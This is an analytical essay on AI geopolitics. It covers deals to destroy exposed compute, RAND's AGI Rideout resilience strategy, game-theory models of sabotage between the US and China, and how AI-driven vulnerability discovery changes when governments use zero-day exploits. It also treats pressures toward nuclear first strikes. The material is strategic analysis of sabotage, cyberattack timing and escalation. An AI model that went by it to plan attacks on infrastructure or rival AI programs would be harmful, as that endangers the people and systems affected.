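China has more than half as much compute as the United States while the deal lasts, but only a tenth as much once each side has destroyed the other's exposed compute. If the United States broke the deal, China would therefore damage its own position in the race by responding as the treaty intended. It would also face an American project that might already have copied out a better AI. If China broke the deal, the United States would have the opposite incentive to respond, because MACD would restore its old lead. The threat is therefore more believable against China than against the United States, though the United States might hesitate for economic reasons.

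*Is it Actually a Deal?* raises the reverse possibility. If China's economy came to depend less on AI chips than America's, China could gain by triggering MACD even if nobody had broken the deal. Both points could be true, since China might come out ahead economically but fall behind in AI. Which mattered more to its leaders would depend on whether they expected another race to superintelligence.

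Davidson also worries that the deal could collapse without anyone carrying out MACD. China would then have far more compute than it would have had without the deal, along with all the published algorithms, and might win the race. Even after MACD, it would keep the algorithms and probably the best chip technology.

### Limiting hardware instead

Davidson proposes reversing the plan's approach. Governments would ban new data centers and chip factories and let AI improve slowly through better software. If the agreement failed, anyone who wanted a very fast intelligence explosion would first have to build the compute, which takes much longer than a crisis lasts. Existing data centers would be less like weapons, and their owners would have less reason to rush.

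In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, a commenter who had helped produce the scenario proposed a similar plan and thought it might gain 15 to 30 years. Another commenter called this proposal one of about five plans that could compete with the original.

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he would be very happy with such a plan, but he preferred his own for several reasons. Governments can't undo the discovery of an algorithm the way they can destroy chips. He also suspects that new kinds of AI are riskier than larger versions of familiar ones. Extra compute makes safer methods practical, such as AI systems that reason in readable text, even if they need ten times as much computation as systems whose reasoning nobody can read.

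Davidson accepts much of this, and agrees that software leaks to hidden projects more easily than hardware does. He suggests reducing the leaks through better security and by favouring algorithms that work well only on very large clusters or on special chips. He is unsure which approach is safer overall, but he argues for starting with software because governments can change course later. If improving the software proves too dangerous, they can lift the ban and build more data centers, although this would take a while. If they build data centers first and then find that MACD is too slow, they will have to persuade the owners to destroy some of the most valuable property in the world.

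## AGI Rideout: the proposal to make AI research survive an attack

AGI Rideout, a strategy published by Frelinger and Mueller of RAND in April 2026, would make American AI research difficult to cripple, so that a rival would gain little by attacking it. The name comes from nuclear planning, in which a force that can ride out an attack does not have to fire on warning. MAIM and Plan A take nearly the opposite approach. Both are meant to keep the peace by leaving each country's compute where a rival can destroy it.

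Besides protecting data centers so that a state can stay in the AI race, the strategy calls for ways to counter new weapons that a rival might develop with AI. These countermeasures make it safer for the state to come second.

### Why the strategy is neither to win nor to slow down

Frelinger and Mueller think an all-out race to AGI is dangerous because it is driven by the belief that the first state to get there will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They want the United States to concentrate on avoiding disaster along the way, however the technology develops, and to leave its future leaders as many options as possible.

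*ANALYTICAL EVALUATION REPORT* (2026), an unsigned blog critique of the strategy, lists five assumptions that a sprint to AGI depends on: the United States gets there first, the benefits come quickly, rivals don't attack in the meantime, the advantage lasts, and the disruption to society stays manageable. Each may be plausible, but if each independently had an 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that all five are true would be only about one third.

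A country can start building resilience without anyone else's agreement, which a negotiated slowdown would require. Resilience also remains useful if countries agree to a slowdown that later collapses.

According to the same critique, the strategy would create a Strategic AI Response Agency to develop countermeasures and a National Intelligence Center for AI to watch for dangerous military uses. The critique calls this contradictory, because the strategy also faults MAIM for assuming that states can tell when a rival is close to AGI. But spotting a new weapon is often easier than judging how capable a model is, since most weapons have to go through testing and production. The critique's objection is stronger for cyberweapons, which may leave no visible trace until someone uses them.

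### Nuclear measures and their AI counterparts

Frelinger and Mueller take inspiration from the developments that stabilized the nuclear rivalry between the superpowers. The main ways of protecting nuclear forces all have counterparts in AI, but none carries over perfectly.

| Nuclear measure | AI counterpart | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| Dispersal: spread bombers over more bases | Spread chips over several sites, and keep copies of the weights elsewhere | Large training runs work best with the chips close together |
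| Hardening: put missiles in concrete silos | Build reinforced or underground data centers, improve cybersecurity and protect staff | A concrete roof does not stop a hacker or a disloyal employee |
| Concealment: hide missiles in submarines | Hide sites, or hide which site is training the best model | Large campuses are visible from space, and secrecy may frighten rivals |
| Reserves: keep some weapons out of the first exchange | Keep spare chips, or plan to take over commercial ones | Idle chips fall behind newer ones, and unused capacity earns nothing |

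Dispersal is the hardest to copy. A bomber works equally well from any suitable base, but the chips in a training run constantly exchange results, and long distances between them slow the work. Suppose a company can build one campus with 100 units of compute or four smaller ones that together do the work of only 80. An enemy is able to destroy one site. If it attacks, the single campus is left with nothing and the four sites with 60. When the chance of attack is p, the two plans give on average

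one campus: 100(1 − p)  
four campuses: 80 − 20p

The four campuses are the better choice if p is above 25 percent. These figures are invented, and the threshold would be lower if spreading the chips out also made an attack less likely. But one attack could still stop all four campuses if they depend on the same power grid or software. In his chapter in Kreps and colleagues, Mueller advises governments to have experts play the attacker, because the most serious weaknesses might not be the most obvious.

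A government could create the reserve without keeping chips idle, by agreeing with cloud companies beforehand that the leading AI project will take over some of their compute after an attack. In the simulation of strikes on compute, pooling chips this way could cancel most of the delay. Backup copies of the weights cost even less, but they give spies another place to steal the weights from.

Much of the expense would fall on private companies. A company that puts the chance of attack at 5 percent will build the single campus, even if its government thinks the chance is 30 percent. It also has no commercial reason to consider how losing its campus would harm national security. Mueller expects companies to resist giving up efficiency unless they are convinced of the need, so a government would probably have to pay them to do it or require them to. The *ANALYTICAL EVALUATION REPORT* doubts the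 strategy's description of itself as "relatively low-cost" and warns that it could slow innovation.

### Three ways to discourage a preventive attack

Protecting AI research is one of three approaches that Mueller sets out in Kreps and colleagues. "Protect and preempt" lowers an attack's chance of success, "threaten and respond" makes the consequences worse for the attacker, and "reassure and reward" makes peace more attractive.

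Protection has the advantage that it does not depend on a rival believing any promise or threat, because the defenses are already in place when the rival decides whether to attack. But the defender has to pay for them in advance, and the more valuable it thinks AGI will be, the more it will mind the delay they cause. The "preempt" part involves destroying a rival's means of attack before the rival can use them. Protecting compute this way could become the first strike that the policy is supposed to prevent, and Mueller warns that it could trigger a major war.

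Threats of retaliation may cost less, since the United States already pays for armed forces that can carry them out, but it is hard to make a rival believe them. The United States could put data centers near cities, so that an attack on them would seem more likely to escalate, though Hendrycks and colleagues recommend remote sites. It could also announce exactly which acts will bring retaliation, but a rival could then safely do anything just short of them. The ability to trace secret attacks would make threats more useful, and Mueller sees no drawback to developing it.

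Reassurance is meant to keep a rival from attacking out of desperation. Japan's leaders went to war in 1941 partly because they saw little future in peace, and Mueller thinks China's leaders might feel similarly if they faced a decisive defeat in the race to AGI. The United States could offer joint research, more openness about its projects, or continuing benefits that would stop if China attacked. It could even leave its AI infrastructure exposed on purpose, but Mueller doubts this would be easy. American AI is spread over many sites and several companies, and much of it has backups, so it would have to be made more vulnerable than it is now.

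The approaches partly conflict. Mueller writes that "one cannot maximize both protection to deter and vulnerability to reassure," and sharing technology with a rival may reassure it but also make it better at attacking. Resilience threatens rivals less than most other military preparations do, because a backup data center gives its owner little power to hurt anyone. Mueller also recommends that the leading country avoid exaggerating what AGI will do for its armed forces. This costs nothing, but AI companies are heard more than the government on this subject and have a reason to exaggerate, since they want to attract investors.

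### Mazarr's case for restraint and resilience

Mazarr combines protection with reassurance in a proposal he calls Resilient Equilibrium. It has four parts:

- The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs, and would show restraint in using new AI capabilities.
- The United States would improve its intelligence on foreign AI programs, on accidents and misuse, and on who was behind any attack.
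- It would keep investing in AI so as not to fall decisively behind.
- It would make both its AI research and the rest of society better able to withstand attacks and accidents.

Mazarr considers the last part the most important, and it goes well beyond data centers. It includes better cybersecurity, disaster recovery, and training people to keep essential services running when some systems fail. He expects the main danger to come from a series of separate threats, such as a terrorist using AI to develop a pathogen, and bombing another country's data centers would not address most of them.

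His argument depends on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly. An AI system might transform software years before it transforms biology, where discoveries need testing, or manufacturing, which requires building factories. The leading country would then not gain complete dominance all at once, and its rivals would have time to respond.

Delaney describes the opposite possibility, an intelligence explosion that turns a small lead into a large one. Resilience would then help the country that is behind much less, because it might save all its data centers and still lose the race. The country in front would also gain little from extra protection in the last months, because a strike that late would cause only a short delay. The countermeasures in AGI Rideout would matter more in this case, if the country behind could develop them fast enough.

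A government might break a promise of restraint once dominance was within reach. Patell and Guest point out that American voters might not punish a president who broke a promise to a foreign rival, especially if the United States gained from it. A stronger safeguard would be what they call a *foreclosure guarantee*, a step that makes the promise very difficult or impossible to break later. Some of the most effective mechanisms depend on technology that does not yet exist. However, if China expected to catch up within a few years, it would need reassurance only until then.

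### What games add to the argument

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026) models the race between the United States and China as a series of games. The first is a *prisoner's dilemma* played only once. Cooperation produces the most economic growth and would leave both countries better off, but each does better by sabotaging the other whatever the other does, so the equilibrium is mutual sabotage.

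Root then adds "wonder weapons" (which an AGI breakthrough might produce), repeated play, and the option of a preemptive strike. Each addition makes competition fiercer and the situation less stable. In the final version, the risks of misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous AI build up over time, which could make cooperation possible.

The invented payoffs below show how such changes work. Each number is what one state receives.

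| Situation | Neither sabotages | Only this state does | Only its rival does | Both do | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic game | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | Sabotage |
| Winner gets wonder weapons | 3 | 10 | −5 | 1 | Sabotage |
| Hostile race brings a shared risk | 3 | 2 | −2 | −1 | Do what the rival does |
| Both programs are resilient | 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.5 | Hold back |

The last row is the formal argument for AGI Rideout. When sabotage does little damage, it is not worth attempting, so neither state needs to trust the other to hold back. In the third row, a state holds back only if it expects its rival to do the same.

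Root's finding about repetition is surprising, because playing a game many times usually makes cooperation easier. A state that sabotages its rival today gives up peaceful rounds later. Suppose both states will stop cooperating for good after one act of sabotage, and let w be the weight that a state gives to each round compared with the one before. It will hold back if

w ≥ (gain from sabotaging alone − value of peace) / (gain from sabotaging alone − value of mutual sabotage)

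Cooperation requires w to be at least 1/3 in the basic game and at least 7/9 (about 0.78) with wonder weapons. A preemptive strike that might end the contest also lowers w by making later rounds less likely. This may explain why repetition does not sustain cooperation in a race that one side could win outright.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, study the choice between a normal pace and a faster, riskier one. Exactly one of two countries develops AGI. It receives A, and the other receives a smaller amount B from adopting the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival speeds up has a lower chance, x. Speeding up also brings an expected cost c from the added risk. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

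(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

If A = 100, B = 20, x = 0.3 and c = 10, the left side is 16, so both countries speed up. If B rises to 60, the left side falls to 8 and an agreement to go at the normal pace can hold. AGI Rideout might raise B, because good countermeasures make coming second less disastrous. But as Abraham and colleagues note, countries may still race when the risks outweigh the advantage of being first, so a higher B makes cooperation possible without guaranteeing it.

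In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) use game theory to argue for a more hopeful conclusion, that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. Small changes to the payoffs in the table can produce either result, so deciding which is right requires estimates of how much the winner would gain and how dangerous the race is.

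A RAND exercise gives some evidence on how people choose when they don't know the payoffs. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes how participants advised the US government on responding to the development of an AGI. Those who thought AGI would give its first owner an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. This fits Mueller's advice against overselling AGI. The evidence is only suggestive, because the participants seem to have brought these beliefs with them, and people who already favour bold action may be quicker to believe in a first-mover advantage.

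### Would a program that can survive an attack alarm a rival more?

The main objection to AGI Rideout is that a rival may be calmer when it knows it could stop an AI project in an emergency. If the project can survive anything short of a major war, the rival loses that option. Supporters of MAIM already regard hardening as a sign of hostile intentions, and the *ANALYTICAL EVALUATION REPORT* warns that China could see hardening as preparation for a bid for dominance.

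Even a company's private precautions could have this effect. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, which developed a champion Go-playing program, as an extension of American state power. Those researchers might take the same view of a company that buried its data center to satisfy an insurer.

Hardening therefore has two opposite effects on a rival that is thinking of attacking. It lowers a, the chance that an attack would stop the project, but it may raise b, the rival's estimate of the chance that the project would otherwise lead to its defeat. If defeat would cost the rival G and an attack would cost it K, attacking is worthwhile when

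a × b × G > K

The table uses invented values, with G = 1,000 and K = 120.

| State of the project | a | b | a × b × G | Does the rival attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed | 0.5 | 0.2 | 100 | No |
| Hardened, and the rival is no more suspicious | 0.1 | 0.2 | 20 | No |
| Hardened, and the rival is twice as suspicious | 0.1 | 0.4 | 40 | No |
| Hardening announced but not finished | 0.5 | 0.4 | 200 | Yes |

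Once the project is hardened, even a rival certain of defeat would not attack, because the attack would probably fail. The danger comes during the hardening, when the rival is already alarmed and an attack would still succeed. Burying a campus would leave the rival years in which to attack. Copying the weights takes much less time, and a company can plan a new data center as several smaller sites from the start.

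If better cybersecurity keeps its hackers out, the rival may also consider a more powerful attack, such as missiles. Using missiles raises *a* again, but it also raises *K*, and by much more if the owner has nuclear weapons. A government that protects its AI only against quiet sabotage might therefore see fewer but more violent attacks.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest here. A missile submarine that survives an attack can retaliate but doesn't become more powerful, whereas an AI project that survives keeps improving. Resilience makes the project's owner less afraid of being attacked and so gives it less reason to strike first, but the rival still has to worry about what the project will produce.

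The other half of AGI Rideout could ease that worry if both countries adopted it. If China could cope with whatever American AI produced, it would have less reason to attack while it still could. The United States would have to accept Chinese defenses that limited American gains from reaching AGI first. Patell and Guest give a precedent from the Cold War, when the United States at times designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than to win a war against the Soviet Union.

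## Software exploits and nuclear arsenals: where the pressure to act first remains

An AI developer can protect its model weights by copying them and its chips by spreading them over several sites. A government that has found a secret flaw in foreign software cannot protect that knowledge by copying it, because every copy becomes useless once the software's maker fixes the flaw. Governments collect such flaws to break into foreign computers, and AI that finds flaws quickly may force them to use their collections or lose them. A nuclear arsenal could face a similar threat if a rival's AI became able to find and disarm it. Governments can use software flaws and nuclear weapons against an enemy, which they cannot do with a data center, so some of the pressure to act first may remain.

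### When to use a secret flaw

A *zero-day* is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, and an *exploit* is a way to take advantage of a flaw. *Crash (exploit) and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025) calls zero-days a strategic resource in US-China competition. Since 2016, China has been turning the East Asian zero-day market into a source for its military and intelligence services.

Using an exploit may reveal it, but waiting gives defenders time to find the flaw themselves. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, built a simple model of this choice. It depends on three things:

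- **Stakes:** what the owner would gain by using the exploit this year. The owner knows the current stakes and the odds of various future stakes, but not when a big opportunity will come.
- **Stealth:** the chance that the exploit will still work next year if the owner uses it now.
- **Persistence:** the chance that it will still work next year if the owner holds it back.

The owner chooses a threshold and uses the exploit whenever the stakes reach it. Let u be the chance of that happening in a given year, G the average gain when it does, and w the value of a gain next year compared with the same gain today. The exploit is then worth

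V = uG / [1 − w × persistence + u × w × (persistence − stealth)]

The best threshold is the one that makes V largest. It follows that the owner should use the exploit now if

stakes > w × (persistence − stealth) × V

The right-hand side is what the owner gives up by acting now. In Axelrod and Iliev's example, a die roll sets the stakes each year, w is 0.9, and stealth is half of persistence. The table gives the best policy when the stakes equal the number rolled, and when they double with each number (1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32). Stakes might follow the doubling pattern if a few crises matter far more than ordinary years.

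| Persistence | Stakes of 1 to 6: use on | Chance of use each year | Doubling stakes: use on | Chance of use each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Any roll | 100% | Any roll | 100% |
| 0.5 | 2 or more | 83% | 3 or more | 67% |
| 0.8 | 3 or more | 67% | 4 or more | 50% |
| 1.0 | 4 or more | 50% | 5 or more | 33% |

An owner can save a long-lasting exploit for a crisis, but should use one that will soon stop working even if the gain is small. Early use also makes more sense when an exploit is hard to detect, because the owner can probably use it again.

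Axelrod and Iliev think Stuxnet, the software that damaged Iranian centrifuges, fits the model. It relied on four zero-days, so its persistence was probably low. (If each had a 90 percent chance of surviving a year, the chance that all four would survive was about 66 percent.) They think China acted too soon in 2010, when it stopped exporting rare-earth minerals to Japan during a dispute over a detained fishing captain. China could have kept that leverage for years, but other countries began developing their own supplies as soon as China used it.

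A blog post from the University of Kent objected that using the model requires guessing probabilities and measuring things that nobody can measure, such as the effect of an attack. This is a good reason not to trust the model's exact thresholds, but the direction of the effects is easier to defend.

The owner of an exploit faces a different pressure from the owner of an exposed missile. A routine software update can make an exploit useless even if no enemy is planning an attack. Using the exploit also rarely protects its owner from harm, which was the most important condition in the nuclear case. The owner has a reason to use it soon, but often only for spying, which seldom starts a war.

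### What AI does to an exploit's shelf life

Persistence could be very high at the time Axelrod and Iliev were writing. They cite evidence that other people independently rediscovered only 3 to 5 percent of the flaws found in two web browsers over three years, which implies a yearly persistence of 98 or 99 percent.

AI has made finding software flaws much faster. According to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, reports of flaws found by AI numbered in the single or double digits through most of 2025. In April 2026, the American AI developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting flaws (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic withheld the model from the public and launched Project Glasswing, which gave it to a group of mostly large American companies so that they could repair their software first. Anthropic's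 *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by May 22 the company and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws.

A flaw stops being useful against a target only after defenders find it, write a fix and get the target to install it. Roughly,

persistence = 1 − (chance that defenders find the flaw) × (chance that the target then installs a fix within the year)

*Vulnerabilities and exploits*, an essay by a co-author of Epoch AI's review of Mythos, guesses that the model and earlier tools together found 70 to 80 percent of the severe flaws in the software it examined. If the figure is 75 percent and the target has a 90 percent chance of installing the fix, persistence is about 0.33. In the die example with stakes of 1 to 6, the owner should use the exploit on any roll. If the target is a power station with only a 20 percent chance of installing the fix, persistence is 0.85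 and the owner should still wait for a 3 or higher. The essay notes that operators of critical infrastructure rarely update their equipment. The pressure to act first is therefore greatest for exploits against well-maintained systems, while the exploits that could do the most physical damage in a war may last much longer.

Fixing flaws has been slower than finding them. By late May, maintainers had fixed only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported in open-source software. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) called the low number suspicious and criticised Anthropic for withholding details. Anthropic had already addressed part of this criticism, saying that most of the flaws were still within the usual 90 days for a fix and that some overloaded maintainers had asked it to slow down.

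A backlog of unfixed flaws gives a government more time to use an exploit, but the government can't tell how much. The flaw that the exploit relies on may already be on a private list awaiting repair, and a cautious government might act as though it were.

AI can also help governments replace the exploits they lose. The essay describes an attacker's arsenal as the flaws it has found minus those that defenders have also found. Suppose each side searches independently. If each finds 5 percent of all flaws, the attacker is left with 4.75 percent. If each finds 75 percent, the attacker is left with nearly 19 percent, a larger arsenal even though it has lost three-quarters of its finds. The arsenal shrinks back to 4.75 percent only when both sides find 95 percent. (If both use similar AI, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender.)

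The essay predicts that defenders will win in the long run, after a difficult transition in 2026 and 2027. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) is less optimistic because programmers keep adding new flaws, so searching may never find them all. If governments could replace exploits faster, they would feel less pressure to use one before it stops working, but they would also be less reluctant to use it, since they could soon find another.

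### Are governments using their exploits sooner?

*Project Glasswing*, an analysis by the research firm Forrester, predicts that governments will move "from hoarding to racing", using their zero-days to steal data or gain footholds in foreign networks. A foothold can remain after the software's maker fixes the original flaw, so it can preserve some of the exploit's value. The Cipher Brief's *Anthropic Mythos* similarly expects intelligence services to scramble as companies fix flaws the services have relied on for years.

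The best data so far do not show such a rush. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) compared 13 organisations in Project Glasswing with 267 Chinese firms that Anthropic's rules excluded. After the project launched, the Glasswing group's disclosures of flaws rose by about 120 percent relative to the Chinese firms. The share of its flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two-thirds from 1.4 percent, and the chance that attackers were already exploiting a flaw when it became public fell by about 70 percent. The number of exploited flaws did not change.

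The rise in disclosures could explain most of the fall in the share. If attackers exploit the same number of flaws while disclosures rise by 120 percent, the share falls by about 55 percent. An unchanged number of exploited flaws is evidence against a large rush to use exploits, but governments could have lost half of their exploits and used the rest twice as often.

It is also too early to see much of the quiet spying that Forrester predicts. Mosk dates each attack by when the public learned of it, not when it began. Axelrod and Iliev cite an average of 312 days before a zero-day attack is discovered. At that rate, an operation that began on the day of the Glasswing announcement would come to light in February 2027.

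Project Glasswing may put more pressure on China than on the United States. The software it made safer is mainly American, so Chinese exploits against that software should expire sooner, while American exploits against Chinese products should be less affected. The difference may not last, because Chinese companies have their own AI. Mosk cites a British government finding that the best Chinese models perform as well on cyber tasks as American models released four to seven months earlier.

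A government that holds an exploit against a rival's AI project has a reason to use it soon, because the project's own AI may find the flaw. This could lead to earlier sabotage of the kind that MAIM relies on. But sabotage may reveal the exploit, so the government might prefer to keep using it to watch the project for as long as it can.

### An arsenal that a rival's AI might disarm

Fear of a rival's AI could affect nuclear weapons more directly. Miles Brundage, in Kreps and colleagues, warns of a state that believes a rival is close to developing AI that could instantly neutralize its nuclear deterrent. Even with incomplete information, that state could feel an overwhelming "imperative to strike first". The asset in danger here is the arsenal, and the threat comes from what the rival's data centers may produce.

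Brundage thinks the usual reasons for expecting restraint are weaker here. During the Cold War, governments had years to develop ideas such as mutually assured destruction and to build contacts between their armed forces. AI could change the balance of power in weeks or months, so a government might believe it had very little time before a point of no return.

He calls this a preemptive war, but it could take two forms. The frightened state could attack the data centers to keep the AI from maturing, which would be preventive. Or it could fire its nuclear weapons because it expected to lose them very soon, which is the original use-it-or-lose-it pressure.

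As Fearon argues, a disarming strike is unlikely to be reliable because nobody could rehearse it. Suppose an attacker must destroy 200 launchers and has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying them all is about 13 percent. At 99.9 percent per launcher, that chance rises to about 82 percent, which still leaves a nearly one in five chance of nuclear retaliation. A leader would also need to trust those percentages, and Fearon doubts that AI could estimate them well without real tests.

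An attacker who disrupted the enemy's command system with a cyberattack might not need to hit every launcher, but Fearon expects the effect to be temporary. The attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the system recovered. If AI made submarines easy to find at sea, a country could hide them elsewhere. Fearon credits Andrew Lim with suggesting that the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.

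Fearon also doubts that any defence could be perfect. Russia appears to have developed a nuclear-powered torpedo partly because it was worried about American missile defences. But countries need time to adapt their arsenals, and some adaptations are dangerous. Fearon mentions missiles that need no further contact after launch and small nuclear devices hidden in the enemy's country. These would be hard for an AI to disable, but also hard for their owner to recall or control.

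Fearon considers a planned first strike unlikely even if AI makes one somewhat more promising. He worries more about fear on both sides during an intense crisis, a problem Schelling studied in the 1950s.

Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe, so war could follow even if Fearon is right about the technology. Sarah Kreps adds that the most dangerous time may be before AGI arrives, when governments cannot tell what their rivals have. She thinks faster and more visible progress could be safer than a long period of uncertainty, while Brundage thinks speed itself makes a crisis more likely.

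Mueller's view also gives some reason for calm. Leaders usually avoid large risks they recognise, and he sees no clear reason why deterrence should work less well for AI unless leaders believe AI has made the world much more dangerous. The disagreement is therefore partly about how easily leaders could come to believe this. Of Mueller's three approaches to preventing attacks, reassurance addresses that belief most directly.

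### How an attack on data centers could lead to nuclear use

Suppose China fears that American AI will soon be able to disarm it, and fires conventional missiles at American data centers. Losing compute gives the United States no reason to fire its nuclear weapons before it loses them. But the United States may not know whether the incoming missiles are nuclear, and it might attack China's missile launchers to protect its remaining data centers.

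Some of those launchers, or the command systems that direct them, might also serve China's nuclear forces. An American attack meant to protect compute could then look like the disarming strike that China feared. Chinese leaders would see their arsenal shrinking and have to decide whether to fire what was left. The crisis would have begun over data centers, but the pressure to fire would come from the vulnerability of China's nuclear weapons.

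Ellsberg's rule shows how the danger grows. The values below are invented and apply to the state that fears being disarmed. N is the value to that state of no nuclear war, F is the value of striking first with nuclear weapons, and S is the value of being struck first.

| Situation | N | F | S | Strike if the chance of an enemy strike exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peace, and leaders think the arsenal is safe | 0 | −95 | −100 | 0.95 |
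| Peace, but they fear an AI-assisted disarming strike | 0 | −95 | −150 | 0.63 |
| War over data centers, and they think the arsenal is safe | −60 | −95 | −100 | 0.88 |
| War over data centers, and they fear a disarming strike | −60 | −95 | −150 | 0.39 |

War and fear of AI together lower the threshold for striking first more than either does alone. War makes holding back less attractive, and fear of AI makes being struck first seem worse. War would also make leaders think an enemy strike was more likely, just as the threshold was falling. The threshold depends on what leaders believe, so it could fall even if the AI lacked the capability they feared.

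Kroenig's objection still applies, because the threshold is 1 in every row if full retaliation makes striking first as bad as being disarmed. The limited nuclear strike that Talmadge describes is more plausible.

A successful attack on data centers could also reduce the pressure to act first, because delaying the feared AI by several years would give the attacker time to make its arsenal safer. A late or partial attack is more dangerous, because it starts a war but delays the AI by only a few months.

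### What would show that this had happened?

A state that used nuclear weapons after an attack on data centers might have feared losing those weapons, but it might also have wanted revenge or a better position in negotiations. Its choice of targets would give a clue. It would aim at enemy missiles and command posts if it were trying to limit the damage from a disarming strike, and at data centers and chip factories if it were trying to stop an AI program.

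Before anyone fired, changes in how a state handles its nuclear weapons could provide evidence of pressure to strike first. A government that sent its submarines to sea and moved its mobile launchers would be showing fear, but those steps would also help its forces survive an attack. The evidence would be stronger if the government let local commanders launch without further orders, or prepared to fire as soon as its sensors detected incoming missiles. It would be stronger still if these changes followed an attack on data centers but not similar attacks on ports or power stations.

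War games could separate the effects of belief from those of capability. Researchers could give every group of players the same forces but tell only half the groups that the enemy's AI might be able to find their submarines. If the groups that were told this used nuclear weapons more often, belief would be the likely cause. This design would avoid the main weakness of RAND's exercise on AGI, in which players brought their own beliefs.

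The closest real evidence so far comes from Russia. In 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and damaged bombers that can carry nuclear weapons, and in October 2026 it struck the data centers that held Yandex's supercomputers. Russia did not respond to either attack with nuclear weapons. But most of its nuclear forces were untouched, and Ukraine had no nuclear weapons and no AI that could threaten the rest, so neither attack gave Russian leaders much reason to think they were about to be disarmed.

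Records of what leaders said to one another would be the most direct evidence, but they can take a long time to appear. Thirty years after the Osirak raid, historians were still learning from new Iraqi sources how Saddam had responded to it.
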